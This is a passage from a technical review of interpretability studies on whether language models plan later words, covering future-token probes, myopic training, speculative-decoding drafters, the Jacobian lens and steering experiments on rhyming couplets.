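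This learned prompt reached more than 48 percent accuracy on the token after next, compared with 20.1 percent for a baseline built from counts of word pairs. Its accuracy on that token peaked at layer 14, in the middle of the network, while accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. The linear probes did much worse, scoring between 20 and 30 percent at layer 14 on most kinds of token, only a little above the word-pair baseline.

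The readout itself partly produces the peak at layer 14, so the peak doesn't show on its own that late layers drop information about later words. A state inserted at layer 27 has only one layer left to act on later positions, and a state inserted at the final layer can't affect them at all. Accuracy therefore has to fall towards the final layer, whatever the late states contain. The model also received the tokens in between as input, and "York" is much easier to predict after "New".

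Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model's confidence in the next token. It was 26 percent where that confidence was below 30 percent, and 95 percent where it was above 90. This is what one would expect if much of the success came from stock phrases and other text that almost continues itself. (Names were not the explanation, since accuracy on them was similar or slightly lower.)

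Hanna and Ameisen's objection about the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 also applies to other predictable text. A good probe will decode later tokens from the hidden states even if the model computes each token only when it reaches that position.

### Properties of a whole answer

Probes can also predict something broader than a single token. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear probes on hidden states from eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the probes predicted six properties of the coming answer. Which layers gave the best predictions depended on the property.

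| Property of the answer | Where the probes did best |
|---|---|
| Length; number of reasoning steps | Middle layers, with a partial decline in the final ones |
| Which animal a story will introduce; which option the model will choose after explaining itself | Late layers, after either a gradual or a sudden rise |
| Whether the chosen option will be correct; whether the model will judge a statement correctly | About equally well in all but the first few layers |

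The middle row best supports the strategy hypothesis among the probing results covered here. The animal and the chosen option come after other words in the output, but probes could decode them most easily from the late layers.

The only baseline was random guessing, and the prompts themselves reveal a lot about the answers. One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out and lists "grocery cart" among the options, so anyone who reads it can predict the model's choice. The model may well have chosen the option before starting its explanation, but the probe can't show whether the explanation or the final choice depended on that early choice. In the animal task, the story's opening line narrows the range of likely animals. The late layers also encode the first word of the continuation, and some first words may occur more often with some animals than with others. A classifier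 that reads only the prompt would test whether the prompt explains the probe's accuracy, and a baseline that uses the next-token probabilities would test whether the first word does.

Dong and colleagues tested their probes on new datasets, for example by training on one collection of maths problems and testing on another. Scores fell but stayed above chance. This rules out quirks of a single dataset as the explanation for the probes' success, but not cues common to all the datasets, such as complicated questions needing more steps.

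Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for the animal and for correctness at later points in the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. If the model represented its choice of animal at every token, accuracy would be more even. But later positions can retrieve the choice from the end of the prompt without copying it, and a probe trained on one position may fail at another where the information is encoded differently. Dong and colleagues leave open whether any of these representations influence the text.

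### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Real information about later tokens could get into a hidden state in two ways, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the present position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same features happen to be useful later. For example, a model that identifies a passage as being about accounting in order to predict the next word also makes "accountant" easier to predict ten words later.

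The difference lies in the training signal. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ stand for the model's weights as used at position $i$. Ordinary training adjusts the work done at position $i$ according to

$$\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ train position $i$ to help later positions, so any pre-caching comes from them. Wu and colleagues' myopic training removes these terms. Later positions can still use earlier states and learn to use them better, but errors at later positions no longer affect how the model learns to compute those states. If the myopic model does much worse than a normally trained one, pre-caching was important; if it does about as well, breadcrumbs are enough.

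They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each step $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing $\sin(10\,x_n)$ in layer 1 at every step, even though the current output never depends on it. When the switch is on, layer 2 adds up the ten stored values. Without these stored values, layer 2 has to compute ten sines at once.

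| Probability $p$ that the switch is on | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, normal training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.0074 |
| Error, myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little. In the normal models, linear probes found $\sin(10\,x_n)$ after layer 1. The probes couldn't have computed it from $x_n$, because the two have almost no linear relationship. At $p = 0.01$, there is a 90 percent chance that no later step uses a given sine, but the model still stored it. So training can lead a model to compute values that later steps probably won't use. Here, the model computed them in the lower of its two layers, the only one whose output later positions can read.

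### The gap on ordinary text

Natural language gave a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on passages of 64 tokens.

| Training | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading earlier states from the normal model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the error by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps about 94 percent of that reduction, losing 0.12. The third row measures how much the normal model's error on the present token rises because it also computes information for later tokens. A model that only has to predict the present token, while another supplies the earlier states, has an error only 0.02 lower than the normal model's.

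Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, both normally and myopically, and found that the gap between the two grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. The gap also depends on the task. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, a normal GPT-2 model got 99 percent of answers exactly right and a myopic one got 26 percent.

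These results make breadcrumbs the better default explanation only for a small model on ordinary text. The largest model tested has 2.8 billion parameters, and the trend suggests that the far larger models now in use do more pre-caching. The 64-token passages are too short to reveal a plan that spans hundreds of tokens, and an average error hides rare tokens that depend heavily on preparation. The method also treats all layers alike. An experimenter could adapt it by blocking the later errors only where they reach the late layers' states, to measure how much the model gains from having those layers in particular prepare for later tokens.

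### Features with no use for the next token

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) propose another explanation, circuit sharing, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature at positions where that feature helps, it may compute it at other positions too. A probe could then decode information about later text from a hidden state where that information neither prepares for later tokens nor helps predict the next one.

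They trained four-layer models on simple children's stories and found a larger gap between myopic and normal training than Wu and colleagues had, with errors of 3.29 and 2.53 respectively. The runs were short, so some of the gap may reflect slower learning. Parts of speech and grammatical roles were about as readable in the myopic models as in the normal ones. In the middle layers, however, the training signal from later tokens contributed more than the signal from the next token to the feature for how far the story had progressed.

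At every layer of a six-layer model of the board game Othello, probes were more accurate on squares that affect which moves are legal next than on other squares, and the gap grew towards the top layer. This fits the refinement hypothesis, at least in a game where the next token is a move.

For Google's Gemma 2 2B, retraining was too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues measured the effects of individual features in the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a hidden state into thousands of features, on the residual stream at layer 15 of 26. They removed one feature at one position, kept the text fixed and measured how far the predictions changed. If $D_{t+j}$ is the change in the prediction of token $t+j$, the score is

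$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j \ge 2} D_{t+j}}{D_{t+1}}$$

A high $Q$ means the feature mainly affects later tokens. In the toy model that stored "pilot" at the word "is", removing the stored number changes the prediction of "a" by 0.005 bits and that of "pilot" by 1 bit, so $Q$ is about 200. In Gemma, features picked at random from the middle of the range scored between about 0.1 and 0.9. The highest score, 13,711, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in code. Features for code, mathematics and text structure were over-represented at both extremes. Because $Q$ is a ratio, a feature can also score high by having almost no effect on the next token.

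They then trained linear maps on the same layer to predict tokens up to five positions ahead, much like the probes in Future Lens, and checked which features the maps relied on. This reliance correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, meaning that features that mainly serve later tokens contributed less to these predictions than features that serve the current one.

That strongly supports breadcrumbs as the explanation of what such probes find. It doesn't show that Gemma lacks plans, because some features clearly affect mostly later tokens. A map trained on general text learns to use whatever helps on average, and it gains little accuracy from a feature that matters once in a thousand tokens. So a future-token probe can score well without using the features most likely to carry a plan. Layer 15 is also in the middle of the network, so running the same removal test on layers 18 to 25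 would tell us more about the late layers, where refinement predicts low values of $Q$.

### Drafting tokens from the model's own states

Engineers can read later tokens from hidden states to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small, fast drafter proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one run. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects. The checking rule preserves the main model's output distribution, so a better drafter only makes generation faster.

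*EAGLE* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) drafts later tokens from the output of the final layer. With the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, always taking the most likely token, the main model accepted 79 percent of first drafts and 67 to 74 percent of the next four. These rates are weak evidence that the final layer itself holds much information about later tokens, because the drafter is closer to a small language model with good inputs than to a probe. It is a transformer layer of its own, and it reads the states at all earlier positions as well as the text. Giving it the token that the model had just chosen raised the speed-up from 1.9 to 2.8 times.

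Comparing drafters that differ only in their inputs is more informative. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B in *EAGLE-3*. They first dropped the requirement that the drafter imitate the final layer's states, then fed it a mix of states from a low, a middle and a high layer instead of the final layer's output.

| Drafter | Tokens per cycle, conversation (MT-bench) | Tokens per cycle, maths (GSM8K) | Speed-up, conversation | Speed-up, maths |
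|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, trained to imitate its states | 4.05 | 4.24 | 3.16× | 3.39× |
| Final layer, without that requirement | 5.37 | 5.22 | 3.82× | 3.77× |
| Low, middle and high layers | 6.13 | 6.23 | 4.40× | 4.48× |

The mix of layers raised the number of tokens per cycle by 14 percent in conversation and 19 percent in maths. So the lower layers hold information useful for later tokens that this drafter couldn't get from the final layer. With the final layer alone, the drafter still managed more than five tokens per cycle.

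Li and colleagues explain the gain by saying that final-layer features are "inherently limited to the next token", because each final-layer state corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores. But a one-to-one correspondence means that the scores hold as much information as the state, and 128,000 scores can hold much more than the identity of the next token. The ablation is better evidence, but it can't show which layer supplied the improvement, because three layers give the drafter three times as many numbers to work with, and the ablation doesn't test three late layers or the middle layer alone.

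### Training on several tokens at once

Some developers train the drafter together with the main model from the start, a method called multi-token prediction. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) points out that the built-in drafters of the Qwen3.5 models work well using only the last layer, whereas the EAGLE-3 drafter for MiniCPM4.1, which its developers added after training, takes input from layers 2, 16 and 29. The paper suggests that joint training makes up for the lack of input from earlier layers.

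The training signal offers a plausible reason, because the final layer no longer learns only from the error on token $t+1$. With a built-in drafter $q$, the error at position $t$ becomes, in simplified form,

$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t^L) \;-\; \lambda \log q(x_{t+2} \mid h_t^L, x_{t+1})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. Training now rewards the final layer for keeping information about token $t+2$, even if it is useless for token $t+1$. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it pays to keep "accountant" in the final state as well as "an". The signal also passes down the stack, so lower layers may prepare more as well.

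This can mislead probing experiments. When the main model writes, its final layer still affects later positions only through the chosen token, and the drafter affects only speed. A probe might find "accountant" in the final layer of such a model, but that copy of the word can't influence what the model writes later. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov list Qwen3.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Preview among the other models with built-in drafters, so a curve measured on Llama 3.1 may not apply to them.

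### What an accuracy curve by layer can establish

For tokens beyond the next one, each shape the curve might take in the late layers has an explanation that involves no late planning.

| Shape in the late layers | Explanation without late planning | Measurement that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | The state settles on the next token, which makes the one after it easier to guess | Accuracy above the next-token baseline |
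| Stays level | The residual stream still carries what lower layers wrote | A probe that gets the middle and late states together, compared with one that gets only the middle state |
| Falls | Late layers erase or recode information that later positions can already fetch from the middle layers | A more flexible probe, trained separately for each layer |

A rise that remains after accounting for the next-token baseline and testing on held-out topics is worth following up. It would mean that late layers make some information about later words easier to decode. That information might not be new, because a late layer can convert what the middle layers held in a complicated form into a form that a linear probe can use.

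A fall in decoding accuracy across the late layers is only weak evidence that they just refine the next-token prediction. It shows at most that these layers don't retain information about the later word, which later positions can still read from the middle layers.

The curve is most useful when it shows no gain in the late layers. If probes with enough training data decode nothing from the late states that they can't decode from the middle states, across many topics and on texts where a plan should matter, then the late layers are probably not forming plans about those words. A positive result gives the experimenter a layer, a position and a word to try changing, but it can't show that the model uses the decoded information.

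## Reading what the model is disposed to say later with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens interprets a hidden state through its effect on the output, whereas a probe looks for information in the state itself. The lens measures how a small change to a layer's state would change the output at the same position and every later one, and uses those effects to turn the state into a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the company's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the lens matches each word with a pattern of internal activity that raises the chance of Claude using it sooner or later.

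### From derivatives to a list of words

The experimenter computes one matrix for each layer, in three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and keep the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. For layer $l$ and position $t$, calculate how much each number in the final state at position $t'$ would change if each number in $h_t^l$ changed slightly. Do this for $t' = t$ and for every later position. The result for each pair of positions is a square matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
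3. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and over about a thousand texts of 128 tokens each.

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^L}{\partial h_t^l}\right]$$

To read any state afterwards, multiply it by the matrix and apply the usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}_l(h_t^l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{Norm}(J_l h_t^l)\big)$$

Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens's matrices, $J_l$ needs no training, because it is computed from the model's derivatives.

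The derivatives for a single text depend on how the model uses a concept in that text. Averaging over many texts keeps the effects they have in common. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, averaging over ten texts was enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding concepts the model uses but does not output.

A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions in which the second is not earlier than the first. Only 128 of them pair a position with itself, and the rest are 43 tokens apart on average. Most of the effects being averaged are therefore on later positions, although each effect on the present position is probably much larger, because the residual stream carries the state directly through the layers at that position. The average excludes effects more than 127 tokens away. The list of words also doesn't show when each word is due, so a high-ranking word could come next or fifty tokens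 later.

In one of the paper's examples, the model must first identify Mars to answer a question whose answer is "red". From the lower layers to the upper ones, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 percent of the model's depth it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38 percent of the depth onward, so "Mars" is never its top token.

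On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step more often than either alternative. Through most of the network, it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the concepts that lead to the output.

### Three regions by depth

The paper numbers layers by percentage of depth. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so "L92" means 92 percent of the way up. Neighbouring samples are about four points apart, which limits how precisely the researchers can locate a boundary. They acknowledge that this spacing also makes gradual changes look sharper.

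The paper divides the model into early, middle and late regions, with the middle running from about 38 to 92 percent of its depth. Four measures support this division. The paper calls the middle region a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a few selected contents to many specialised systems.

| Measure | Early region | Middle region | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
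| Next-token accuracy: how often the lens's top words include the model's predicted token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Peakedness: how far a few words stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence: how often the same word stays on top at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
| Dimensionality: share of the stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the lens's word directions | Small | Much larger | Rises again |

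A copying task shows the change in the final layers. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the top token was "nine", then "seven", then "edly" again.

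The last third of a model starts 67 percent of the way through its layers, so about three-quarters of that third lies inside the middle region. In an 80-layer model with the same proportions, layers 54 to 73 would hold lasting, abstract content, and only the top six or so would switch to predicting the next token. This is evidence against the idea that the whole last third only refines the next-token prediction. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a concept can persist in the late layers without affecting any later word.

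### How much of the late change is built in

The model's architecture makes the final layer's derivatives for later positions exactly zero, and just below that layer, only a few attention layers remain to carry an effect to those positions. Near the top, the Jacobian lens must therefore stop detecting effects on later text, whatever the model has learned. On Sonnet 4.5 this happens one layer earlier because the researchers usually measured effects on the penultimate layer, after finding that including the last one could add noise.

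We can work this out for the earlier toy model, which stores "pilot" or "baker" at the word "is" as a 4 or −4 that the unembedding ignores.

At "is", the derivative of the final state is the identity matrix, because the layers above only add fixed amounts. At the next position, the second number of the final state decides between "pilot" and "baker". In both texts, it changes by 0.36 for each unit of the stored number. Because of the rescaling step, it also changes by −0.48 for each unit of the first number in the "pilot" text and by +0.48 in the "baker" text. Averaging the two texts cancels the 0.48s and leaves the 0.36, so the lens adds 0.36 times the stored number to the second number before unembedding. The table gives the lens's readings for the "pilot" text as the probabilities of "a", "pilot" and "baker", in that order.

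| Layer | Stored number | Full lens | Present effects only | Later effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.37, 0.61, 0.02 | 0.63, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | No reading, since every effect is zero |

The full lens shows the hidden plan that the logit lens missed, but later stops showing it. Between layers 2 and 3, "a" overtakes "pilot" because the state changes. At layer 4, "pilot" loses its lead over "baker" even though the stored number is still 4. The lens correctly reflects that nothing above layer 4 can use that number, but this follows from the architecture and would be equally true of an untrained model.

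This objection applies at least partly to all four measures. It applies most to dimensionality, which depends only on the matrices and the unembedding, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves attribute its final rise to $J_l$ approaching the identity. Next-token accuracy has to rise in the last layers, where the lens turns into the logit lens. Peakedness and persistence depend on the model's actual states, but the experimenter sees those states through the same changing matrix. Persistence has to end up close to that of the model's own predictions, which usually differ from one token to the next.

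The wiring doesn't determine where the change begins or how abrupt it is. A model could in principle pass a great deal to later positions through its last five attention layers. The logit lens is a useful check because it applies the same matrix at every depth. From about 62 to 92 percent of the model's depth, its readings increasingly match those of the Jacobian lens, including the unspoken concepts, and then both shift to the next token. The loss of later effects therefore cannot fully explain the change. Still, any readout through the unembedding must end on the next token, so this shift does not show that the model has deleted everything else.

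The researchers also built one version that uses only present-token effects, with attention between positions switched off, and another that uses only effects on later tokens. They report that their variants gave fairly consistent results in recovering unspoken concepts and in how much removing the corresponding directions changed the output. A concept like "Mars" therefore shows up even when the lens excludes effects on later tokens, so its appearance isn't evidence that the model is preparing later words. These tests counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, so they don't locate the late boundary. Plotting persistence separately for the two versions would be more informative. If lasting concepts disappeared at 92 percent depth even in the later-token version, while several attention layers still remained, that would be a finding about the model.

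### Evidence that does not rely on the lens

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the regions without using the lens. They mixed the starting vectors of two country names in varying proportions and measured whether each layer's state was closer to one country or the other. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it settled on one country and switched abruptly to the other when the proportions crossed a threshold. This supports the lower boundary of the middle region. The switch was equally sharp in all later layers, so the experiment gives no sign of an upper boundary.

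In an arithmetic test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute 21, then 42, then 49 to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". To change one of these values, the researchers shifted the state at one layer by the average difference between prompts with that value and prompts with another. Changing 21 flipped the answer only at around 71 percent of the depth, changing 42 only at around 79 percent, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. In this test, the last third of the layers works out the answer rather than only adjusting an existing guess. However, the answer is the next token, so this still counts as refinement under the definition used in this report.

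Removing a concept at different depths separates its use in saying a word from its other uses. The prompts implied a concept without naming it. For example, they mentioned croissants and the Louvre, then asked the model to name either the country being described or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" between 75 and 92 percent of the way through the layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it between 38 and 54 percent hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. The experiment took its directions from the lens but measured the model's own behaviour, which the lens does not determine. The results suggest that a concept in the late layers mostly pushes the model to say the word, while in earlier layers the model can use the same concept for other purposes, including avoiding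 the word.

To test whether these concepts reach later positions, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the user's message. The model usually named the word at the point in its answer where it reported the thought, and not earlier. The researchers then searched the weights for attention heads that copy the lens's word directions faithfully from one position to another. Switching off the 1 percent of heads that did this best cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads at the same depths did not reduce it.

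Those heads lie mostly in the first half of the middle region, below the last third. This fits the layer-skipping and layer-freezing results, where later text depended much more on the lower and middle layers than on the late ones. Part of the pattern may come from the selection method, because the lens's directions occupy fewer dimensions in that range and a single head can carry a larger share of them.

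### What the average favours

Why should an average of thousands of different matrices show anything readable? Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, answer this by splitting the lens's response to a direction $v$ into three factors:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final layer, over later positions and texts. It is large for changes that grow through the layers and still have an effect many tokens later. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect points in the same direction at different distances, and $\rho_c$ is high if it does so in different texts. A document's topic should have high values of all three, while a part of speech, which changes at every word, has a low $\rho_\tau$ because its effects partly cancel.

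This adds a second circularity, in the middle region. The lens is biased towards slowly changing information, so its readings persist from token to token partly because of how it works. Near the output, the matrix approaches the identity and this bias weakens, so the readings would persist less even if the model kept representing the same concepts.

The theory also implies that the lens is poorly suited to detecting a plan for one specific later token. Suppose one direction affects a single token among the next 100, and another has an effect of the same size on all 100. Averaged over those positions, the first effect is a hundredth of the second. A stored rhyme word can still show up, since many texts contain words that matter later, but a general theme tends to show up much more strongly.

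Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that had to track three hidden quantities moving around a ring at different speeds. The lens ranked the quantities from slowest to fastest in every training run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second. In four open language models, the lens's leading directions scored well above random ones on the three factors. The researchers measured this halfway through each model's layers, so the late layers remain untested.

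They also propose a family of lenses that multiply the effect at distance $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. Setting $\omega$ to 0 gives the ordinary average over later positions, and higher values pick out information that changes quickly. At $\omega = \pi$, for instance, effects that reverse sign at every token add up instead of cancelling. So far, they have tested these lenses only on the toy task. Using the lenses on a language model's late layers could show whether those layers lack information about later tokens or hold fast-changing information about them that the standard lens suppresses.

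### Moving the lens's endpoint

If a region of readable content is a property of the model, it should stay in the same place when the experimenter measures effects on a different endpoint. Wang and Reid (2026) varied the endpoint in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, using Huginn, a model by Geiping and colleagues that lets the user choose the number of passes through its four-layer core. They ran 16 passes on the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" and fitted lenses that ended at different passes.

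| Endpoint of the lens | Passes at which "Tokyo" ranked first |
|---|---|
| Pass 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Pass 8 | 7 |
| Pass 12 | 10 and 11 |
| After pass 16 | 14 and 15 |

All four lenses read the same states from a single run, yet the readable region moved with the endpoint. With only a few endpoints, content also seemed to build up over successive passes. That trend disappeared when Wang and Reid fitted a lens to the end of every pass, which kept the distance to the endpoint nearly constant. Huginn repeats the same layers and receives its input again at each pass, so an ordinary transformer need not behave this way. An experimenter could easily run the same check on one by ending the lens at 75 percent of the depth and seeing whether lasting concepts now fade just below that point. If they do, their fading at 92 percent in Claude would look like a property of the method.

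Wang and Reid also studied Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers, with mixed results for its late layers. They described each state as a combination of up to 25 word directions and counted a word as present if its coefficient exceeded 5 percent of the state's length. On a prompt about sport, related words that the model never said appeared 123 times in layers 24 to 48 and not at all in the last eight layers, where words it did say appeared 116 times. On a prompt about the largest land animal, however, unspoken words such as "mammal" and "vegetation" appeared 42 times in layers 24 to 48 and 37 times from layer 55 upwards, which is more per layer.

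Even the zero for the sport prompt is not clear evidence that the model had dropped the topic. Wang and Reid attribute the zero to the size of the coefficients, not to which words the procedure selected. The threshold rises with the length of the residual stream vector, which usually grows towards the final layers, so a concept that stayed the same size could still fall below it.

### The chess model and the question of reach

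A chess experiment shows that the Jacobian lens can be much more accurate than the logit lens in the late layers. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained the 40-layer model Qwen3-14B to explain and choose chess moves, and fitted a Jacobian lens to it. On ordinary written chess reasoning, the Jacobian lens gave the upcoming piece at layer 28 about 94 percent of the time, while the logit lens did so roughly 0 percent of the time. By layers 34 to 38, both were close to 100 percent. The test covered five of the six kinds of piece, because the tokenizer splits "rook" into several tokens.

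Layer 28 is 70 percent of the way up, just inside the last third, so the model's choice of piece was usually fixed before the logit lens showed any sign of it. But the piece was probably the next token. The logit lens shows what the model is about to output, and it could hardly approach 100 percent at layer 34 if the piece were due several words later. The 94 percent therefore shows that the Jacobian lens can identify the next token at an earlier layer, but not that the lens or the model predicts further ahead in the text.

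Kshirsagar also applied the lens to four silent steps, at which the model feeds its final hidden state back in place of a word. The readings there were close to noise. That could have been a failure of the lens, but two other results suggest it was not. The states at these steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between different boards, and replacing them with random vectors of the same length did not reduce the share of legal moves. Checks like these make a blank reading stronger evidence, because a lens can miss a concept that is present. Wang and Reid found that a lens fitted to the final output of the looped model Ouro gave only punctuation for the first three of its four loops, although lenses fitted to the end of each loop found the unspoken concept "Italy" from the second loop on.

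The lens will miss some plans for simpler reasons. It has one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and a plan with no short name may not appear at all. In Claude, the words active at any moment account for at most 10 percent of the variation in its internal state. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised behaviour can bypass these word-like representations.

Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models, so anyone can look for words that the lens ranks high at one position and that appear in the text twenty tokens later. These matches are easy to overrate, because a word that suits the topic may appear anyway. A fair test would fix the distance in advance, compare each word with others that suit the topic equally well, and count the high-ranking words that never appear. It should also report the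 late layers separately and leave out the final layer, where the lens has no later effects to measure.

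## Changing a suspected plan in rhymes and simple sentences

Once a probe or a lens has found a representation of a later word, the next step is to replace it with the representation of a different word and let the model continue. If the original representation was a plan, the new word should appear where the old one would have, and the words before it should change to lead up to it. The first result would show forward planning, and the second would show backward planning.

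Replacing a suspected plan with a different one is the most demanding current test, because success shows that a particular piece of information has a particular effect. Success is also unlikely to be an accident, since few kinds of damage would make a model write a sensible line ending in "green", while many would stop it from writing "rabbit".

Most of this work uses rhyming couplets, in which the first line determines how the second line's last word must sound but leaves the words in between open. Choosing between "a" and "an" before a noun is a shorter version of this task, with only one word in between.

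### The carrot couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back with an attribution graph and found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the second line.

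To test these features, they suppressed both and amplified a "green" feature from another poem, making the change at one token at a time. This affected the final word's probability only when they made the change at the line break. They also traced what led the model to write "like" and found that the "rabbit" features helped activate features for comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". So the stored word influenced the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself.

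In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder has no features for some words or because the model doesn't always plan.

The same couplet gave a different result in Google's Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which rhymed without any sign of a plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model ended its line with "a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where cues for the sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select the word.

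Nainani and colleagues did find some planning by their criteria when the model wrote short programs. One program sorted a list by each item's second element, which requires a "1" several tokens after the list's name. Suppressing a feature for "1" made the model write a closing bracket instead of a comma, and the "1" never appeared. But closing the bracket left no place for the "1", so that change alone could explain why it never appeared, which weakens the evidence for planning.

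### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs no transcoder. They averaged the residual stream at one layer and one token over 85 first lines from a rhyme family, such as words that rhyme with "light", and did the same for another family. The steering vector is

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{target}} - \bar h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

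where each $\bar h$ is an average state. They added $s$ to the stream at that layer and token on 20 new lines, sampled 50 continuations of each, and counted how many ended in the target rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In all but the weakest rhymers, the target rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme did without steering.

To check the words in between, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. With the first line gone, only the wording of the second could favour one rhyme over another. Unsteered lines led back to their own rhyme more often than chance in every model, and steered lines led to the target rhyme at a similar rate. They conclude from this that planning is present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

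In the Gemma models, the plan seems to represent a rhyme sound more than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light" after a line ending in "tight", the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, often ended its line with the exact word that Anthropic's researchers injected.

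They also steered answers to questions, for example from "elephant" towards "whale". In all 23 models, this shifted the mix of "a" and "an" in the expected direction. But a steering vector that encoded only "the next noun starts with a consonant" would have the same effect, and the changed article could then lead the model to write a different noun.

An experiment on Gemma3 27B separated these two routes. The model read that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, then completed "Now there". Steering it towards the answer "1" made it write "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When the researchers wrote "is" into the text without steering, the model never answered "1". Steering must therefore have affected the number by a route other than the verb. But the effect was rare. Across ten test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" 9.4 percent of the time, and a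 single question at 93 percent would account for nearly all of that average.

### Requiring both kinds of planning

Hanna and Ameisen applied their two conditions for planning to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They started with 458 descriptions of professions and objects that call for "a" or "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time.

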